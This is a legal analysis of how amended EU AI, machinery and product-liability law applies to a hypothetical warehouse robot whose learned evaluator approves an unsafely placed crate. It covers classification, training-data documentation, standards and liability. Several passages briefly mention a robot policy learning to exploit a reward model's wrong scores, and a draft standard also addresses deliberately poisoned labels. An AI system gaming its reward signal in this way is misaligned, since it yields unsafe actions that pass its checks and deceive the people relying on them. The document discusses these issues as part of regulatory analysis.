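Article 60a could allow the robot maker to test the crate robot in a working warehouse. The Member State must first adopt a framework for such tests, and the maker must agree a test plan with the national authority. The conditions include obtaining informed consent from the people involved and reporting serious incidents.

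The Commission must reintroduce the other requirements through machinery law, by adopting delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain the requirements for the system itself, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

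To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by about the start of April 2028. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two months.

No draft of the delegated act appears to be public yet. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) wrote in August that the Commission had launched a proposal, but they cited no text and said nobody knew precisely how the requirements would carry over.

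The list of articles omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out the duties of companies that use high-risk systems. These include following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and telling workers about it before using it at their workplace. Article 26 no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission does not have to reproduce it. The warehouse in the crate case still has duties under general workplace safety law, but none of these AI Act duties.

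### Double regulation or a gap in protection

The main argument for the change is that machine manufacturers faced two overlapping laws. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine. It says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

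The risk of two separate assessments was smaller than this suggests. The 2024 Act already made the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product's own safety law, and it let companies combine the paperwork. In May 2026 the Commission described these arrangements as a way to avoid any duplication.

A better argument is that requirements written for machines may suit them better. The AI Act's rules on training data also have to work for software that screens job applicants, so they cover discrimination in detail. Discrimination is relevant to a model that detects people near a robot, but hardly to one that only detects crates.

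Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the EU has replaced clear requirements with rules whose details are not yet settled, and that workers should not have to wait until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

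They overstate the immediate loss in two respects. First, they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, but its Annex III already requires self-evolving safety systems to record data on their decisions. If the forklift's model has fixed weights, that duty applies only on the broad reading of "self-evolving", so on the narrow reading their complaint about missing records is justified. Second, the amendment postponed the requirements by a year for all products in the AI Act's Annex I, not only machinery. Even under the old timetable, the requirements would not yet have applied to a crate robot sold in March 2027.

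Moving machinery to Section B matters most if the Commission is late. The AI Act's requirements will apply to medical devices, which remain in Section A, from 2 August 2028 even if the Commission does nothing, but warehouse robots will face no equivalent requirements until a delegated act applies. The EU's record with AI deadlines is not encouraging. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards, then missed the extended deadline that August.

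Under the amendment, a system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to meet the AI requirements in Annex III until machinery has its own AI standards. But Annex III will contain no such requirements until the delegated act applies, and, as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can explain how to fulfil a legal duty but cannot create one. Only one of the AI Act's harmonised standards had been published by October 2026. It covers quality management and does not specify how many overhanging crates an evaluator may approve.

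### What now counts as a safety component

The delegated act will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so the AI Act's definition of a safety component still matters for robots. That definition is wider than the one in the Machinery Regulation because it also covers components that are not sold separately.

Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The 2024 text already contained both alternatives. The amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. According to the recitals, the provider determines that purpose.

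Two new paragraphs in Article 6 clarify which AI systems count as safety components. Under paragraph 1a, a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides this exception if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the definition just by describing its product as a quality-control tool.

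The definition in Article 3(14) covers danger to property as well as to people, while paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. Paragraph 1a seems to exclude an evaluator whose mistakes could crush goods but not hurt anyone, even though the definition alone would include it.

The most detailed official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May and open for comment until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of the year as the planned date for adoption, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. The draft predates the amendment, so it quotes the old definition and gives an outdated list of the articles that apply to Section B. Its explanation of the two alternatives remains useful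 because the amendment kept both.

The draft expressly includes false positives among the failures that can make a system a safety component. The danger must be more than theoretical in the product concerned. For example, an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its mistakes lead to discomfort or higher bills.

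### Testing a "task success" scorer

Suppose the evaluator supplier in the crate case advertises its product as a tool that scores whether a robot has completed its task, and does not mention safety in the documents. The evaluator then has no safety function based on the supplier's description alone.

The supplier's materials have to be consistent, though, because the Commission would judge the intended purpose from all of them, including instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Excluding safety uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales video shows the evaluator preventing accidents.

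In the run-time version of the case, paragraph 1b is a problem even for a consistent supplier, because a false positive releases an overhanging crate above an aisle where people walk. This resembles the gas appliance, where an optimisation tool controls something dangerous.

The draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and the false positive made the robot more dangerous than it would have been with a working evaluator. The supplier could reply that the evaluator added no danger, because without one the gripper would have released every crate, including this one. But the comparison with a working evaluator fits the draft better, because the draft's examples of endangerment include preventing a protective response. The crate robot's protective response was to keep the gripper closed and call a person, and the score of 0.97 prevented that.

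The same evaluator can have a different status in another robot, or at another stage of development:

| Use of the evaluator | Can a false positive endanger someone? | Part of the robot? | Safety component under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides whether the gripper opens | Yes | Yes | Yes, under paragraph 1b |
| Counts completed tasks for a monthly report | No | Yes | No |
| Passes or fails trial videos before release | Yes, indirectly | No | Probably not |
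| Supplies rewards during training | Yes, indirectly | No | Probably not |

The last two answers follow from the word "component". The draft describes a safety component as a system that is, or is meant to be, part of a product. The reward model is not part of the finished policy, so it would fall outside the definition even if an injured worker successfully argued that the definition also covers components of an AI system and that the policy is such a system.

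Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment left this exclusion unchanged. The exclusion covers the policy supplier's training runs and the robot maker's laboratory trials. It does not cover the supplier's sale of the evaluator, but that sale alone does not make the evaluator high-risk.

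### Why outside assessment matters again

A safety component is high-risk only if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. In its draft guidelines, the Commission interprets this condition broadly, to cover any product that faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale. This includes products that a manufacturer may assess alone only if it follows harmonised standards. On this reading, the condition covers products in both parts of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I.

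The law firm's article *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that many businesses had assumed self-assessment kept them out of the high-risk category, and describes the Commission's reading as materially broader than many of them expected. The amendment partly supports that reading. It confirms that manufacturers of Section A products containing high-risk AI can still choose self-assessment based on standards, which implies that self-assessment does not rule out high-risk status.

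Whether the crate robot meets this condition depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving behaviour". On the narrow reading, a built-in evaluator with fixed weights does not bring the robot into Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. If no other category covers the robot, the evaluator is not high-risk, however dangerous its mistakes are, and the delegated act will not cover it in 2028.

On the broad reading, if the maker relies on the evaluator for safety, the robot is in Annex I and the evaluator is high-risk. The policy probably is too, because it is part of the same product and its failures can also injure people. The dispute may therefore also determine whether the maker will ever have to meet the new AI requirements.

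### Robots that other product laws cover

Some robots remain in Section A because a different safety law covers them. A surgical robot is a medical device, and medical devices above the lowest risk class generally need a notified body. If a learned evaluator checks whether the robot has closed a blood vessel, an evaluator failure would endanger the patient, so the AI Act's requirements will apply directly from 2 August 2028. The Commission can limit some duties where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. A hospital robot that only carries linen is normally not a medical device and falls under machinery law.

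Radio equipment is also in Section A, and almost every modern robot has Wi-Fi. This could have brought the crate robot back under the AI Act, because manufacturers must use either harmonised standards or a notified body to show that they meet some requirements of radio law, such as those on the use of the radio spectrum. The new Article 6(1c) prevents this, because an outside assessment does not count if it is required only because of a risk unrelated to health and safety.

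Article 2(2)(p) of the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance, but it is less certain whether a humanoid home robot that cooks, carries laundry and lifts furniture is one. The exclusion dates from a time when appliances performed a single task.

If the humanoid counts as a household appliance and has Wi-Fi, radio equipment law governs its safety. The manufacturer can then assess its safety itself, even without following harmonised standards, as the Commission notes in the draft. The learned evaluator that checks the robot's movements is therefore probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and the delegated act on machinery will not apply to it. General consumer safety law and the Product Liability Directive still apply. As a result, a robot that works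 around children could face fewer AI-specific requirements than a warehouse robot that works around people with safety training.

If a warehouse also uses a robot's evaluator to score how well employees stack crates, the evaluator may be high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III of the Act lists monitoring workers' performance as a high-risk use. The requirements for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, and moving machinery to Section B of Annex I does not affect them.

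### When a general model is the judge

Many learned evaluators start as general vision-language models, and a robot maker could also simply prompt such a model to judge a video. The AI Act's separate rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They still apply when the model is used in a machine, because they concern the model rather than the robot.

Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This last duty is the most useful to a robot maker, but it does not require the provider to test the model on robot videos, for example to check whether it can detect that a shelf blocks the view.

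A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, does not have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. An evaluator supplier that starts from such a model may therefore receive very little information about it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a supplier that adapts the model generally becomes a general-purpose model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

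Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55, because the Act treats these models as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment in the code that requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks. These duties concern large-scale harm, so one badly placed crate is not a systemic risk, although a blind spot in a model that supervised thousands of robots might come closer to being one.

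The model provider may still have to report the crate accident to the EU's AI Office if the run-time judge is a model with systemic risk and a broken shoulder is serious enough. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include those in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes serious harm to a person's health. The robot maker has no duty under the Act to report serious incidents, and an equivalent duty will come into machinery law only with the delegated act. Until then, the maker must still inform the authorities under ordinary machinery rules if the robot presents a risk.

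A company that sells a general model as a judge for any robot task must also describe it carefully. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. A supplier that does not want its evaluator used as a safeguard should say so clearly in all its materials and not advertise it with pictures of robots working safely among people.

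### No claim for damages

The AI Act does not itself give an injured person a claim for damages. It works through requirements, supervision and fines. Article 85 allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but that article does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Where the Act mentions compensation, as in its rules on real-world testing, it refers to existing liability law.

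Article 110 does apply, and it lets consumer organisations bring representative actions over breaches of the Act. That would not help the warehouse worker, because she was not hurt as a consumer, and such actions depend on rights to compensation in other laws.

She therefore has to rely on the Product Liability Directive or national law. A breach of an AI safety requirement could help her prove that the robot was defective, but only if the requirement applied when the maker sold it. For a robot from March 2027, she can cite the Machinery Regulation's rules on falling objects and control systems, but not yet a legal duty to state how often the evaluator is wrong.

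## What must be documented about the evaluator's training data

The maker of the crate robot does not yet have to state how often its evaluator is wrong, but it must keep a technical file on the robot. To find out why the evaluator approved an overhanging crate, an investigator would need to know which recordings the evaluator learned from and how people labelled them. The Machinery Regulation requires the maker to record very little of this. The AI Act requires much more, but its documentation requirements do not apply directly to warehouse robots.

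### The technical file for a machine

Under Article 10 of the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must complete the file before first supplying the machine and keep the file for at least ten years afterwards. If the robot comes from outside the EU, the importer must ensure that national authorities can obtain the file for the same period.

Annex IV, Part A lists what the technical documentation must contain. Most items, such as drawings, the risk assessment and test results, are the same for a robot as for any other machine. Points (m) and (n) cover software and data.

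Point (m) covers "the source code or programming logic of the safety related software". An authority can demand this by reasoned request if it needs the code to check whether the machine meets the safety requirements. This works well for a coded speed limiter, because an inspector can read the program and see which speeds it allows.

In Article 3(35), the European Union defines source code as the currently installed version of the software, written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The short program that compares the learned evaluator's score with 0.9 and opens the gripper fits this definition, but the evaluator's weights do not. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers that the evaluator ignores the back edge of a shelf.

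An authority could argue that the weights are "programming logic", a term the Regulation leaves undefined. They determine each image's score much as a programmer's conditions would, and if they were excluded, point (m) would not cover the part of the software that made the mistake. The maker could reply that nobody programmed the weights and that an inspector would learn nothing from them. But with a copy of the weights, the authority could test the evaluator on its own pictures of overhanging crates without having to interpret the weights themselves, which is a good reason to call them necessary for checking compliance.

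The training data is harder to fit into point (m). Some evaluators learn from preference labels, each recording which of two attempts a person judged better. These labels and the training videos shape the weights, but they are neither code nor logic, and they are not installed on the robot.

Point (n) applies to sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous machines in which sensor data controls safety-related operations. The maker must describe, "where appropriate", the main features and limits of the system and of the "data, development, testing and validation processes used". The run-time version of the crate robot meets this condition because camera images determine whether the gripper opens. Point (n) does not depend on the disputed term "self-evolving", so it covers an evaluator with fixed weights.

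The description can be very general, however. A maker might write only that the evaluator learned from a large and varied collection of robot videos and performed well on others. It is also unclear whether "data" stands alone or belongs with "processes". If it belongs with "processes", the maker would describe how it handled the data rather than what the data contained. Neither reading requires the maker to hand over any videos. The maker could also cite the words "where appropriate" as an excuse for saying less, but it could hardly do so for a camera check that is the only protection against falling crates.

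Point (g) is more useful in the release version of the case because it requires the results of the tests the maker ran to verify conformity. If the maker relied on ten thousand trial placements, those results belong in the file, and an authority can ask how the maker scored them. The authority can therefore learn about the evaluator even though it was never on the robot.

A supplier that sells its evaluator as a safety component is a manufacturer and must keep its own file. Under point (k), the robot maker then includes a copy of the supplier's declaration of conformity, which does not describe the training data. An authority would have to ask the supplier for that description.

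### Records of versions and decisions

The technical file mainly describes the robot as the maker sold it, but Section 1.2.1 of Annex III also requires records after the sale. The control system must keep a log of the intervention and of the version of safety software for five years after each upload. Systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also record data on the decisions of software that ensures a safety function, and keep each record for one year.

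If the maker uploads a new version of the evaluator on 1 June 2027 and the crate falls on 1 October, the version log must last until June 2032, but the record of the 0.97 score need only last until October 2028. An authority that opens an investigation in 2029 could identify the version that was running but still have no record of the decision that released the crate. If "self-evolving" excludes models with fixed weights, the maker never had to record that decision.

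The version log may also contain less than an investigator needs, because the wording could mean copies of the software or only a list of version numbers and dates. A list would show that version 1.1 was running, but an investigator would need its weights to rerun it on the accident video. Sixteen gigabytes cost little to store, so a careful maker would keep every version, with a note of what changed in the training data.

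Section 1.1.9 applies to every machine, whether or not its software learns. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. The maker must also protect software and data that are critical for compliance against accidental or deliberate corruption. Because this provision applies to data as well as software, it covers the evaluator's weights even if they are not source code. The argument that it also covers training videos on a supplier's server is weak.

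The records under section 1.2.1 serve "exclusively" to show a national authority that the robot conforms to the requirements. The section does not give the injured worker a right to see them, so she would have to rely on a court's power to order disclosure. It also does not specify who stores them. If they exist only on the robot's drive, they could be lost when the warehouse replaces the robot.

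### What the AI Act requires for data

Article 10 of the AI Act regulates the quality of the data as well as the paperwork, requiring data sets to be relevant to the system's intended purpose, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and gaps as possible. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act defines training, validation and testing data separately. Developers use training data to fit a model's learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the model and tune the training process, and testing data for an independent evaluation before sale.

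Representative data for the crate evaluator would have to include the kinds of shelf, crate and lighting found in the warehouses where the robot will work, because Article 10(4) requires providers to take account of the setting. Labelling a video of an overhanging crate "success" would be an error if the label is supposed to mean a safe placement.

Providers must also manage how they collect and label data, examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps. They must formulate their assumptions about what the data measure, a duty that is particularly relevant to reward models. For example, when Wu and colleagues labelled video frames by their position in time, they assumed that a later frame is closer to success. Once a provider writes that assumption down, a reviewer can ask whether it holds when the robot knocks something over near the end of a task.

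Article 11 requires technical documentation before sale, and the AI Act's own Annex IV lists the contents. It is far more specific than point (n) of the Machinery Regulation's Annex IV. Where relevant, the provider must describe:

- where the training data came from, its scope and its main characteristics
- how the provider obtained and selected it
- the labelling procedures and cleaning methods.

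The provider must also describe the validation and testing data, include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and explain why its performance measures are appropriate. Overall accuracy would be hard to justify as the only measure for an evaluator that sees mostly successes. Smaller companies may provide all this in a simplified form, which the Commission still has to establish.

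The documentation describes the data, which stays with the provider. However, a notified body examining that documentation under Annex VII of the AI Act gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its work, remotely if appropriate.

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, the same period as under the Machinery Regulation. It must keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

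These duties apply directly to the provider of an evaluator in a surgical robot, for example, but not to the maker of the crate robot. However, the delegated act on machinery must reflect both these duties and the quality management rules in Article 17, which include procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing and retaining data.

The European Parliament and Council left Article 18, Annex VII and Article 25, on cooperation between suppliers, off the list. Leaving out Article 18, which contains the ten-year period, makes little difference because machinery law has the same period. Leaving out Annex VII means that the Commission does not have to give notified bodies the same access to robot training data.

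The Commission's new power allows it to add health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, but the list of documents is in Annex IV. The Commission can partly get around this, because the technical file must show how the maker met every applicable requirement in Annex III. If the Commission required training data to be representative, the maker would have to document how it met that requirement. How much detail authorities receive will depend on how precisely the Commission words the requirement.

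### Whether a robot's training data includes the reward model's data

In the training version of the crate case, the evaluator learned from, say, 40,000 labelled videos, and the policy learned from the evaluator's scores. Because the robot contains only the policy, it is unclear whether a description of the robot's training data must include the 40,000 videos. The AI Act does not mention reward models, and its definitions support either answer.

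On a direct reading, the videos are not the robot's training data. The Act defines training data as data used for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". The videos were used to fit the parameters of the evaluator, which is not part of the finished robot. The policy's parameters were fitted to its own attempts and their scores. This reading also keeps the policy supplier's documentation within practical limits. The evaluator may have started as a general vision-language model, and if the data behind every earlier model counted, the supplier would have to describe a vast collection of text and images it has never seen.

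An inclusive reading starts from the function of the scores. If a person watched the attempts and marked the successes, that would be labelling, and the provider would have to describe the procedure. A reward model serves the same function, so it would be odd if replacing the person with a model freed the provider from explaining how the labels were produced. Annex IV also requires the provider to describe its use of third-party pre-trained systems and tools, and to state what the system "is designed to optimise for", which for a policy trained with a reward model is the reward model's score. Article 15 gives some further support, because its cybersecurity rules cover attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", so a component can matter under the Act even if it isn't shipped.

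The direct reading fits the definition better, but it only partly protects the policy supplier. The scores helped to fit the policy's parameters, so they are training data on either reading. A score of 0.9 for an overhanging crate is an error in that data. To minimise such errors, the supplier would have to check a sample of the scores, for example by having people look behind the shelf. It would also have to disclose that it used a reward model and what the policy was trained to optimise. The direct reading does remove any duty to ensure that the evaluator's 40,000 videos were representative and to describe how people labelled them.

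The policy supplier could also argue that no "data set" existed, because developers in reinforcement learning often generate attempts, use them for one adjustment and discard them. Article 10 applies its quality criteria only "whenever such data sets are used", so this argument, if accepted, would exempt the kind of training in which a policy can learn to exploit wrong scores. The Commission could prevent that by expressly including in the delegated act data that a developer generates and scores during training.

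The documentation duty is clearer when the evaluator only chooses which recordings the policy will imitate. Annex IV requires the provider to explain how it selected its training data, so the evaluator belongs in that description. When the evaluator decides whether a policy is released, it is part of the testing procedure, which the provider must also describe. The word "independent" in the definition of testing data matters here, because if the robot maker tests a policy with the same evaluator that rewarded it, the test will miss the evaluator's mistakes that the policy learned to exploit.

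For a robot sold in March 2027, only point (n) of the Machinery Regulation's Annex IV could require the maker to document the evaluator's training data. Whether placing a heavy crate above an aisle is a "safety related operation" is unclear, because the Regulation does not define the phrase. If it is, the maker must give a general account of how the policy was developed, and that account would be incomplete without the reward model.

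### Getting the information from suppliers

A robot maker can describe only what its suppliers tell it. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the AI Act therefore requires the provider and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component "used or integrated" in the system to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, breaches of this duty can lead to fines.

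A run-time evaluator clearly falls within this rule if the system is high-risk. A reward model that stayed on a server was arguably used to make the system, not used in it. The same paragraph's next part, on voluntary template contracts, covers tools "used for or integrated into" high-risk systems, which fits such a reward model better. The difference in wording may be accidental.

Third parties are exempt from the written agreement if they make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A research group that publishes a specialised evaluator under such a licence could avoid the agreement if its model counts as a tool or component. The developer of an open general-purpose model would still need one if a provider builds that model into a high-risk system.

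Article 25(2) applies when a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. A robot maker might do this by using a "task success" scorer as a safeguard. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

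Article 25 does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission does not have to reproduce it. The maker of the crate robot therefore must obtain the information by contract. It could ask the evaluator supplier for a description of the data, the instructions to labellers, notice of every new version and a stored copy of the weights. In the training version, it would also have to ask the policy supplier whether a reward model was involved, and require that company to obtain the same information from the evaluator supplier.

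Suppliers have legitimate reasons to resist sharing training data. The data may be their main commercial advantage, and videos from one customer's warehouse may show things that customer's competitors should not see. As a reasonable compromise, the supplier could provide statistics instead of videos and run the evaluator on test clips that the robot maker chooses. If the supplier refuses, the maker still has to meet the safety requirements, and a physical safeguard, such as a steel bar behind the shelf, may be easier to justify than an evaluator with undocumented training data.

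### An example file for the crate robot

The table shows what a candid file on the evaluator might contain in the run-time version of the case. The entries are invented. The third column gives the legal position for a robot sold in March 2027 whose maker relies on the evaluator for safety. The last column shows what the AI Act would require if it applied directly.

| Item | Entry in the file | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
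|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of the videos | 31,000 from laboratory robots and 9,000 from two warehouses | Arguably required | Required |
| Failures and unsafe successes | 3,200 labelled failures (8%); no separate label for crates that reached the shelf but were unsafe | Arguably required | Arguably required |
| Camera views | 38,800 videos from the front only, 1,200 from the front and side, none from behind | Arguably required | Arguably required |
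| Labellers and instructions | Six contract workers, told to mark "success" if the crate rests on the correct shelf | Voluntary | Required |
| Agreement between labellers | 94% on 1,000 videos that two people labelled | Voluntary | Arguably required |
| Known blind spots | The camera cannot see the back edge of the shelf | Required | Required |
| Results of contrast tests | Approved 3 of 100 crates that stuck out at the front and 96 of 100 that stuck out at the back | Voluntary to run, required to report if used to verify conformity | Voluntary to run, required to report |
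| Version history | Version 1.0 at sale; version 1.1 uploaded on 1 June 2027 after training on 2,000 more videos | Required for uploads after sale; the note on training data is voluntary | Required |

Several items are only "arguably" required under the Machinery Regulation because they depend on how much detail point (n) demands. But a maker that knows about the blind spot must include the resulting hazard in its risk assessment and document the protective measures and any remaining risk. Whether the AI Act requires the share of failures and the camera views is arguable, because Annex IV requires the "main characteristics" of the data without listing them. A provider would struggle to explain why these are not main characteristics of a data set for judging success from video.

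The 94% agreement between labellers looks reassuring, but most of it could arise by chance because nearly all the videos show successes. Suppose both labellers marked 920 of the 1,000 videos as successes and 20 as failures, and they disagreed on 60, with each marking 30 failures that the other called successes. Each person therefore marked 95% of the videos as successes. If they had assigned the same proportions at random, they would have agreed on:

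0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the videos

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. At least one of the two people marked 80 videos as failures, but both marked only 20 of them. This second figure matters more for a safety check because the evaluator has to learn from these labels what a failure looks like.

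In the crate case, even perfect agreement between the labellers would not have revealed the fault. Both watched the same front view, so both would have marked the overhanging crate as a success. They would also have followed their instructions, because the crate was on the right shelf. To get a useful label, the supplier would have needed a rear camera or someone to measure the overhang.

Once someone has thought of the contrast test, its one-line result reveals this hazard without the rest of the file. But the entries on cameras and labelling instructions give a reader the reason to test crates that stick out at the back, and they may suggest other tests that the supplier never ran. They also help after an accident. If the supplier responded by adding more videos from the same front camera, a reader could tell from the file that version 1.1 was unlikely to have fixed the problem.

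### The state of European data-quality standards

The AI Act does not specify what share of failures makes a data set "sufficiently representative". Technical standards are supposed to make such requirements workable, and the most relevant one is prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of data sets. According to DIN's project entry, work began in September 2024. The standard will define measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness for training, validation and testing data. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July.

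Davenport (2025), who leads the working group responsible for the draft, outlined its June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft had separate chapters for raw data and annotations, which makes sense for evaluators because a good video can have a misleading label. The chapter on annotations included a section on "poisoned" ones, meaning labels that someone has deliberately corrupted. Another chapter covered the "semantic independence" of testing data, which presumably means that test videos should not be near copies of training videos. None of the chapter titles mentioned data for reward models. Davenport also asked for more experts, especially on how organisations govern data sets throughout the data sets' lifetime.

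*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure to make up for delays. It lets the two European standards bodies skip the final vote on a draft when the public enquiry has a positive outcome, and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. Companies get standards sooner, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

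The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its application date as 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision. Because the AI Act treats data management as part of quality management, the standard should help a supplier organise its labelling and storage, though the supplier could still collect the wrong videos. A draft on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026. Luxembourg's list also includes unfinished standards on bias and on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision.

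Companies can already use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. Part 4 includes guidance on labelling training data. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, the project to adopt that part as a European standard, was at the enquiry stage in November 2024. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), published the same month, maps the relevant regulations and standards.

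Following these documents does not create a legal presumption that the data is good enough. The maker of a robot sold in March 2027 can still apply the ISO/IEC guidance and describe it in the technical file, because Annex IV, point (f), of the Machinery Regulation covers other specifications that a maker uses where harmonised standards are missing. The maker will have to decide for itself how many overhanging crates the training videos should include.

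## Which companies answer for the injury under the Product Liability Directive

Liability under the Product Liability Directive is strict, so the worker with the broken shoulder does not have to show that anyone should have noticed the missing camera views in the evaluator's training videos. The companies can still argue that a wrong approval is not a defect, and those further up the supply chain can argue that they did not make a defective product or component.

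### Which losses count

Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to people, so the warehouse company cannot claim for the days it had to close the aisle. The worker can claim for her injury and the resulting material losses, such as medical bills and lost income. Article 6 also covers an anxiety disorder that she develops after the accident, if it is medically recognised. National law decides whether she receives money for pain and suffering, so compensation for the same fracture can differ between Member States.

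Suppose the crate also crushes her phone and a scanner that belongs to the warehouse. She can recover the cost of the phone even if she uses it for work calls, because Article 6 excludes only property "used exclusively for professional purposes". That exclusion covers the scanner and the machine parts in the crate. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software firms, notes that the new rules drop the old €500 deduction from property claims. Nicolas points German consumers to the new claim for lost data, which would cover private photos on the phone if she had no backup.

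An insurer that has paid for her operation may be able to sue in her place, because Article 5 also allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's right by law or contract. The robot maker may therefore face an insurer with experienced lawyers rather than an individual worker.

### When a wrong approval is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks either the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the safety that EU or national law requires. The crate robot could be defective on the second ground alone, because the Machinery Regulation requires precautions against falling objects.

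Expectations of safety are harder to determine. Recital 30 of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) refers to the safety that the public at large may expect, so the views of the worker or the maker are not decisive. The public can reasonably expect a robot not to leave a heavy crate hanging 15 centimetres over a place where people walk, even if it does not expect the robot to put every crate on the correct shelf. That expectation concerns what the robot does, so the evaluator's high average accuracy does little to show that the robot met it.

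The maker's better argument is that no safeguard is perfect and that human forklift drivers also leave crates in dangerous positions. Article 7 requires the court to consider all the circumstances, so the court could consider this comparison, but the Directive does not specify how much weight to give it. In MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, the Swansea professor Andrew Tettenborn asks what safety people should be entitled to expect of a program that learns by itself. That question is easier to answer in the crate case, because people had firm expectations about goods on high shelves long before robots used machine learning.

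Article 7(2) lists factors that the court must consider, and several of them help the worker:

- **Foreseeable use.** The maker could foresee that people would use the aisle and that a later crate would jolt the shelf. Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A sign telling staff to keep out of the aisle would therefore not be enough.
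- **Learning after sale.** The court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.
- **Time.** The court normally judges a product by the date on which the manufacturer first supplied it. If the manufacturer keeps control, the relevant date is when that control ends, and under Article 4(5) the ability to supply software updates is enough for control.
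- **Safety law.** Mandatory requirements count even where the breach does not settle the case.

Timing could matter a good deal for learned evaluators. If the maker sells the robot in March 2027 and can still update it when the crate falls in October, research published over the summer can affect what people were entitled to expect. Under Article 7(3), however, the release of a better evaluator does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

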